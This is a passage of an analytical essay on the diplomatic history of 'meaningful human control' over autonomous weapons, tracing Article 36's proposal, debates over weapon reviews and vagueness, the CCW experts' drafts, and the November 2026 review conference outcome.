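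In an invented example, ten vehicles stand in a field 500 metres square. A commander who has been watching the field can treat them as one objective. The vehicles then disperse along five kilometres of road, with a village halfway, and later scatter across a district 50 kilometres square. The weapon, the number of vehicles and the order to destroy them stay the same, but the area is now 10,000 times the size of the field. The commander no longer knows what is near each vehicle, and the order now allows the weapon to search for the vehicles and attack them wherever it finds them. Because no single kilometre makes the difference, each extension of the area is easy to defend by comparison with the one before.

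The 2016 paper admits that the law alone does not settle how large a single attack may be. The Protocol requires a "specific" military objective but gives no maximum size for an objective or an attack. Its one partial limit is that forces may not bombard several clearly separate military objectives in a town, village or similar concentration of civilians as if they were one. That might protect the village on the road, but not farms scattered across open country. Fighting vehicles are also an easy case, since they are military by nature and remain so wherever they go. If the group were made up of requisitioned lorries, the commander would also lose track of which ones were still lawful targets.

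The admission weakens any claim that existing law confines autonomous weapons to small attacks, but it strengthens the case for a new rule. How urgent the rule is depends on whether armed forces will stretch the concept. The NGO predicted that they would, but cited no case. The ICRC's papers describe current practice as mostly restrained, with armed forces typically using these weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and under supervision. They also report the development of swarms and pressure to loosen those restraints.

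Governments have a further reason to define an attack broadly. Several, including Britain, France and Germany, say that civilian harm should be weighed against the military advantage of the attack "as a whole". The more an attack includes, the more military advantage they can weigh against each civilian death. The ICRC accepts this approach for coordinated strikes, such as loitering weapons sent against the radars of a single air-defence system, but insists that the whole must be a finite event with defined limits.

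### Why not leave it to weapon reviews?

Some states proposed relying on national weapon reviews instead of the explicit requirement that the NGO wanted. Britain said in 2015 that the review process "has been developed exactly for situations like the one we are now facing". Jensen also relies on reviews, provided they are rigorous and continue as a weapon learns, though he acknowledges that states do not always carry them out.

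Article 36 answered in an April 2016 briefing paper, which reported that fewer than 30 states were known to have a review process, that no state had to disclose its findings, and that there was no evidence of reviews having prevented the adoption of problematic weapons. Since reviews are largely secret, the lack of evidence doesn't show that no review has ever done so. The paper's better point is that reviewers have no agreed standard for how much human control the law requires, so two careful teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon. Also, only states thinking of acquiring the weapon would review it.

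Thomas Nash had raised a more basic difficulty in Geneva in 2015. Reviewers assess a weapon in its normal, intended use and do not rule on individual attacks. Nash asked what ensures that forces will use a weapon only for defence if reviewers approve it only for that purpose. Moyes added in 2016 that if autonomy broadens the meaning of "attack", it also undermines the tests that reviewers apply.

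The ICRC takes a more favourable view of reviews. It thinks a rigorous review should already impose many of the limits it recommends, and that states must repeat the review if learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets. But it says reviews are no substitute for international rules. It wants a new treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and to restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians. Such rules would give reviewers something definite to check, whereas merely requiring "meaningful" control would leave them to decide what the word means.

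### Is "meaningful" too vague?

Several states made this complaint at the April 2015 meeting. The meeting's report, as quoted by Crootof, says they found the concept "too vague, subjective and unclear". It also records a concern that using the concept as a legal criterion could undermine existing targeting law by introducing ambiguity. Crootof shows that states could interpret the phrase very differently. One might require a person to approve each action of a weapon, another might accept a person who can veto it, and a third might count the original programming as sufficient control, in which case the phrase would prohibit almost nothing.

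Moyes replied in 2016 that such critics "miss the point", since "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as open to interpretation until states specified the elements of control. He also suggested that some diplomats were uneasy with the phrase because it had not come from a government, which may be true but doesn't affect whether the phrase is clear.

His reply answers anyone who prefers a different adjective, but not those who don't want to add a new standard to the existing rules. Specifying the elements also helps less than he suggests. As Crootof points out, states would then argue about what counts as "sufficient information" or "proper training" instead of what counts as "meaningful". That is progress, since evidence can inform an argument about training, but the terms are still vague. Supporters of the phrase have conceded that it is vague too. In a report for ICRAC, Amoroso and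 Tamburrini (2019) praised its "constructive ambiguity" and set out to give what they called a placeholder more precise content.

Vagueness alone would not disqualify meaningful human control as a legal standard. Crootof notes that states already prohibit weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate" or cause "unnecessary suffering", and that these standards settle extreme cases but leave room for honest disagreement about the rest. She gives the example of antipersonnel mines, which campaigners argued were already illegal because they were inherently indiscriminate. The United States answered that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not indiscriminate. The general standard did not resolve the dispute, and in 1997 most states settled it for themselves with a treaty that specifically banned antipersonnel mines.

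## What the idea changed in diplomacy

In April 2015, Article 36 suggested that governments that found its phrase vague should ask the CCW for talks on what it means. Such talks were the second of three steps that Article 36 proposed to delegates that week. States would first agree that people must have meaningful control over weapons. They would then work out what this requires, including by looking at how they controlled the weapons they already had. Article 36 had said that its concept was not a framework for developing fully autonomous weapons. It expected the answers to show that such weapons could not meet the requirement, and it expected states to then ban them.

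Article 36 hoped that the next review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, in November 2016, would agree a mandate to negotiate new rules. These conferences take place about every five years. The NGO objected to a proposed "legal pause" during which development could continue. In its experience, governments that oppose a ban on a harmful weapon often argue that the weapon must be legal because nobody has prohibited it. It took some encouragement from Britain and France, which had told the meeting that they did not intend to acquire fully autonomous weapons. That promise constrained them little as long as each government could decide for itself which weapons were fully autonomous.

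### How many states took it up

Human Rights Watch counted at least 9 states that addressed human control in statements to the 2014 meeting, and at least 27 in 2015. Over both years, at least 12 states called such control necessary. Denmark wanted all use of force to remain under meaningful human control, and Croatia said that prohibiting weapons without such control "should not be something unthinkable".

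The count shows that the subject spread quickly, but it is a poor measure of support. It covers only statements posted on the UN's website, so it could have risen simply because more delegations posted theirs. It also includes mentions that were not endorsements. Israel is among the 27, although it had argued in November 2014 that a requirement of meaningful human control was unnecessary. Others were sympathetic but undecided, such as the Czech Republic, which wanted decisions to kill to remain under meaningful human control and said the challenge was to work out what that would involve.

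The count is even weaker evidence that the chart had an influence. Article 36 announced the chart during the opening debate on 13 April 2015, the same day that Croatia, Japan and South Korea delivered statements on human control. Delegations normally prepare such statements before they arrive. The chair had also circulated a background paper that, by the NGO's account, already recognised meaningful human control as a central concern. The chart may have influenced statements later in the week, such as Colombia's on the last day, but there is no evidence that it did. The NGO's memoranda of 2013 and 2014 are more likely influences, because it had addressed them to CCW delegates well before the 2015 meeting.

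A state's use of the word "control" is weak evidence of Article 36's influence. Human Rights Watch traces the idea in disarmament law back to a 1907 convention on sea mines, which allowed unanchored mines only if they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. The full phrase "meaningful human control" is better evidence, because Denmark, Croatia, the Czech Republic and the Netherlands all used it in 2015, two years after Article 36 began promoting it.

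### "Judgment" or "control"

The United States and Israel preferred "appropriate human judgment" to "meaningful human control". The American wording is older than the NGO's. The Pentagon's November 2012 directive on autonomous weapons already required designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Human Rights Watch thought the two phrases seemed meant to express the same idea, but that "control" was more likely to ensure that people could reverse a machine's decision about a particular attack.

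The words also differ over when people have to be involved. Israel argued that developers and armed forces already exercise appropriate human judgment when they design, test and deploy a weapon. A missile's designers may have exercised good judgment, but they can't intervene if it picks out the wrong ship two years later. "Control" is harder to apply to these earlier stages, although the post on the ICRC's blog did so by treating programming as a form of control.

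The American term, "judgement", has a merit that campaigners tended to overlook, which is that it covers whether an operator has a basis for acting. An operator with an abort switch and no information has some control but no basis for using it. Article 36 makes the same complaint about a person who presses a button when a light comes on. Its account of control therefore includes judgement, and the dispute is about whether judgement is enough without the power to act on it. By March 2016, the CCW members that had spoken on the subject were using "control" more often.

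### What the phrase lost as it spread

UNIDIR warned in 2014 that the phrase "meaningful human control" was spreading without the words "over individual attacks". Without those words, a government could claim meaningful control over a weapon simply because its ministry had tested it thoroughly. The omission is easy to miss because the shorter phrase sounds just as strict.

The phrase soon reached bodies outside the CCW in this shorter form. In November 2015 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights declared that machine autonomy in selecting human targets "should be subject to meaningful human control". In 2016 two UN special rapporteurs recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that require no such control. Human Rights Watch reported both statements in its 2016 memorandum. Neither mentions individual attacks, but they are good evidence that the NGO's vocabulary had spread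 to human rights law.

Human Rights Watch kept the longer idea and cited a 2007 International Court of Justice judgment as legal support. The court held that a state is responsible for a private group's violations only if the state had effective control over the specific operation in which they occurred. Control over the group's overall actions was not enough. The judgment shows that a court can apply a test tied to particular operations, but that test determines when a state must answer for what others did and doesn't oblige the state to exercise control in the first place.

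Scholars also took up the phrase, mostly to supply the definition it lacked. Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote for ICRAC, which campaigns on these weapons, and focused on the diplomatic question. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed the principle from the weapons debate into a general theory of responsibility, which researchers later applied to cars and hiring software.

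### The NGO's later proposal

Article 36 also changed its own position. In 2015 its only test was whether a weapon allowed meaningful human control, and it wanted states to ban any that did not. In a 2021 leaflet and a 2024 submission, it proposed that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, prohibit those that people cannot meaningfully control, and accept duties of control over all the others.

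The ban on targeting people applies even when the user has control of the weapon. A sentry gun that fires at any source of body heat inside a fenced, empty strip of land would be illegal even if its user knew the strip perfectly and could switch the gun off at any moment. A missile that searches for armoured vehicles could remain lawful if its user limited where and for how long it searched.

This proposal is more practical than the 2015 one because an official can usually tell from a weapon's target profile whether it targets people, without first settling how much control counts as meaningful. It also gives states something to agree on while they argue about the rest. But it means the NGO no longer relied on control alone to justify a ban. The proposal closely resembles the ICRC's, but that does not show which organisation influenced the other.

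### The experts' draft

In 2023 the CCW's members instructed the Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, did this through a "rolling text", a draft he revised between sessions.

The early drafts came closest to the NGO's ideas. The July 2024 draft counted a weapon as autonomous even if it required "only nominal human input after activation", as in the NGO's example of an operator who presses a button when a light comes on. Article 36 (2024) welcomed this as a protection against loopholes, and treated the draft's "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" as equivalent to meaningful human control. By November 2024 the draft also prohibited the use of weapons that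 operate without such control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

Later versions were weaker. The draft of 18 December 2025, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the draft treated this as a duty without making clear that a weapon lacking such control should be prohibited. It cared more about this omission than about the choice of term. The chair had also deleted a requirement that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it. Those words are close to Moyes's list from 2016, but reliability and predictability are such common engineering terms that the similarity doesn't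 show where the drafters found them.

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair also moved the phrase on human judgement and control from the part of the draft about existing law to the part about duties specific to autonomous weapons. Before the move, Article 36 (2025) had insisted that the experts keep the link between human control and compliance with international law, which it called central to the whole text. The move matters to the argument over individual attacks because the phrase had supported the view that the law already requires human control, and now looks like a new obligation, which states can decline to accept.

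On 3 September 2026, the experts were still arguing over the paragraphs on the role of people. The chair took the main ones out of the formal sessions, saying that delegations would discuss them that night "in an informal setting" (United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The experts adopted their final report the next day.

One change reversed the word order, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". In the earlier phrase, "human" naturally applies to both nouns, but in the later one the control could belong to a machine, such as an automatic cut-off. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the experts to attach "human" to both words. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one, telling the meeting that the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.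 In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

Turkey's second point is compatible with what Article 36 wanted, since the NGO accepted that a commander could launch a weapon and have no further contact with it if the attack was small and brief enough. The first point is more damaging, because if the phrase neither describes an existing obligation nor creates a new one, it does not require anyone to do anything.

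| Date | Source of the wording | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Pentagon directive | appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force |
| April 2013 | Article 36 | meaningful human control over individual attacks |
| July 2024 | Experts' draft | context-appropriate human involvement and judgement |
| November 2024 | Experts' draft | context-appropriate human control and judgement |
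| December 2025 | Experts' draft | context-appropriate human judgement and control |
| September 2026 | Final session of the experts | control and human judgment |

The wording of the drafts owes at least as much to the Pentagon as to the NGO. The drafts use "appropriate", "human" and "judgment", which were all in American policy before the NGO coined its phrase, and omit the NGO's "meaningful" and "individual attacks". Moyes had objected in 2016 that "appropriate" depends on the context, and the experts then added "context" to the phrase. Only the word "control" remains from the NGO's version. The United States had not wanted that word, and the NGO was not alone in promoting it.

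Article 36's influence is uncertain even where the experts did what it had asked. In February 2025 the NGO warned that describing an autonomous weapon as an "integrated combination" of parts could suggest that all the parts had to be in one physical unit. The final definition omits "integrated". But a draft of June 2026, more than a year after the NGO's comment, still contained "functionally integrated", and the chair said the change was meant to avoid terms that delegations might understand differently. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes the final definition as covering weapons and components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sari thinks the looser wording could cover sensors and other equipment that merely might feed information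 to a weapon. The sentence he quotes has no equivalent of the 2024 passage on nominal human input.

Supporters of a treaty still thought they had enough to start negotiating one. In September 2025, 42 states had called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 such states. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the final report as an incomplete record of the progress, but a good enough foundation. Turkey maintained that the experts' work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

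### The decision of 21 November 2026

Ten years after the date the NGO had hoped for, the CCW's members met in Geneva for another review conference. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 members could block a decision.

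Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes the bargaining in detail in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At the start of the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. Supporters then gave up one term after another. The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements, and later simply an instrument. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions", a phrase close to the CCW's full name, the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons. Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and they were gone by half past three.

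The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They gave themselves two years to develop the rules and left open whether these would be legally binding. This goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument, but it is not the mandate to negotiate a ban that Article 36 wanted in 2016. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the agreement a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

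Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in his headline, though most of the last-minute objections he describes were Russian. Both governments opposed new binding instruments and argued that existing law was sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March 2026. The Science Diplomat reported in November that Washington had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Neither government has to defend weapons without human control in order to oppose binding rules, which exposes a weakness in the NGO's 2015 plan. The plan was based on the assumption that states which accepted the principle would find a ban hard to refuse, but in practice they could accept the principle, help to write a description of it, and still refuse to be bound.

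Some observers and former military officials now want states to consider a process outside the CCW. The 1997 treaty on antipersonnel mines is a precedent. Its supporters negotiated it outside the CCW so that no single government could block it. A treaty made that way could require human judgement over every attack, as the NGO originally asked. It would bind only the states that joined, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined the mine treaty.
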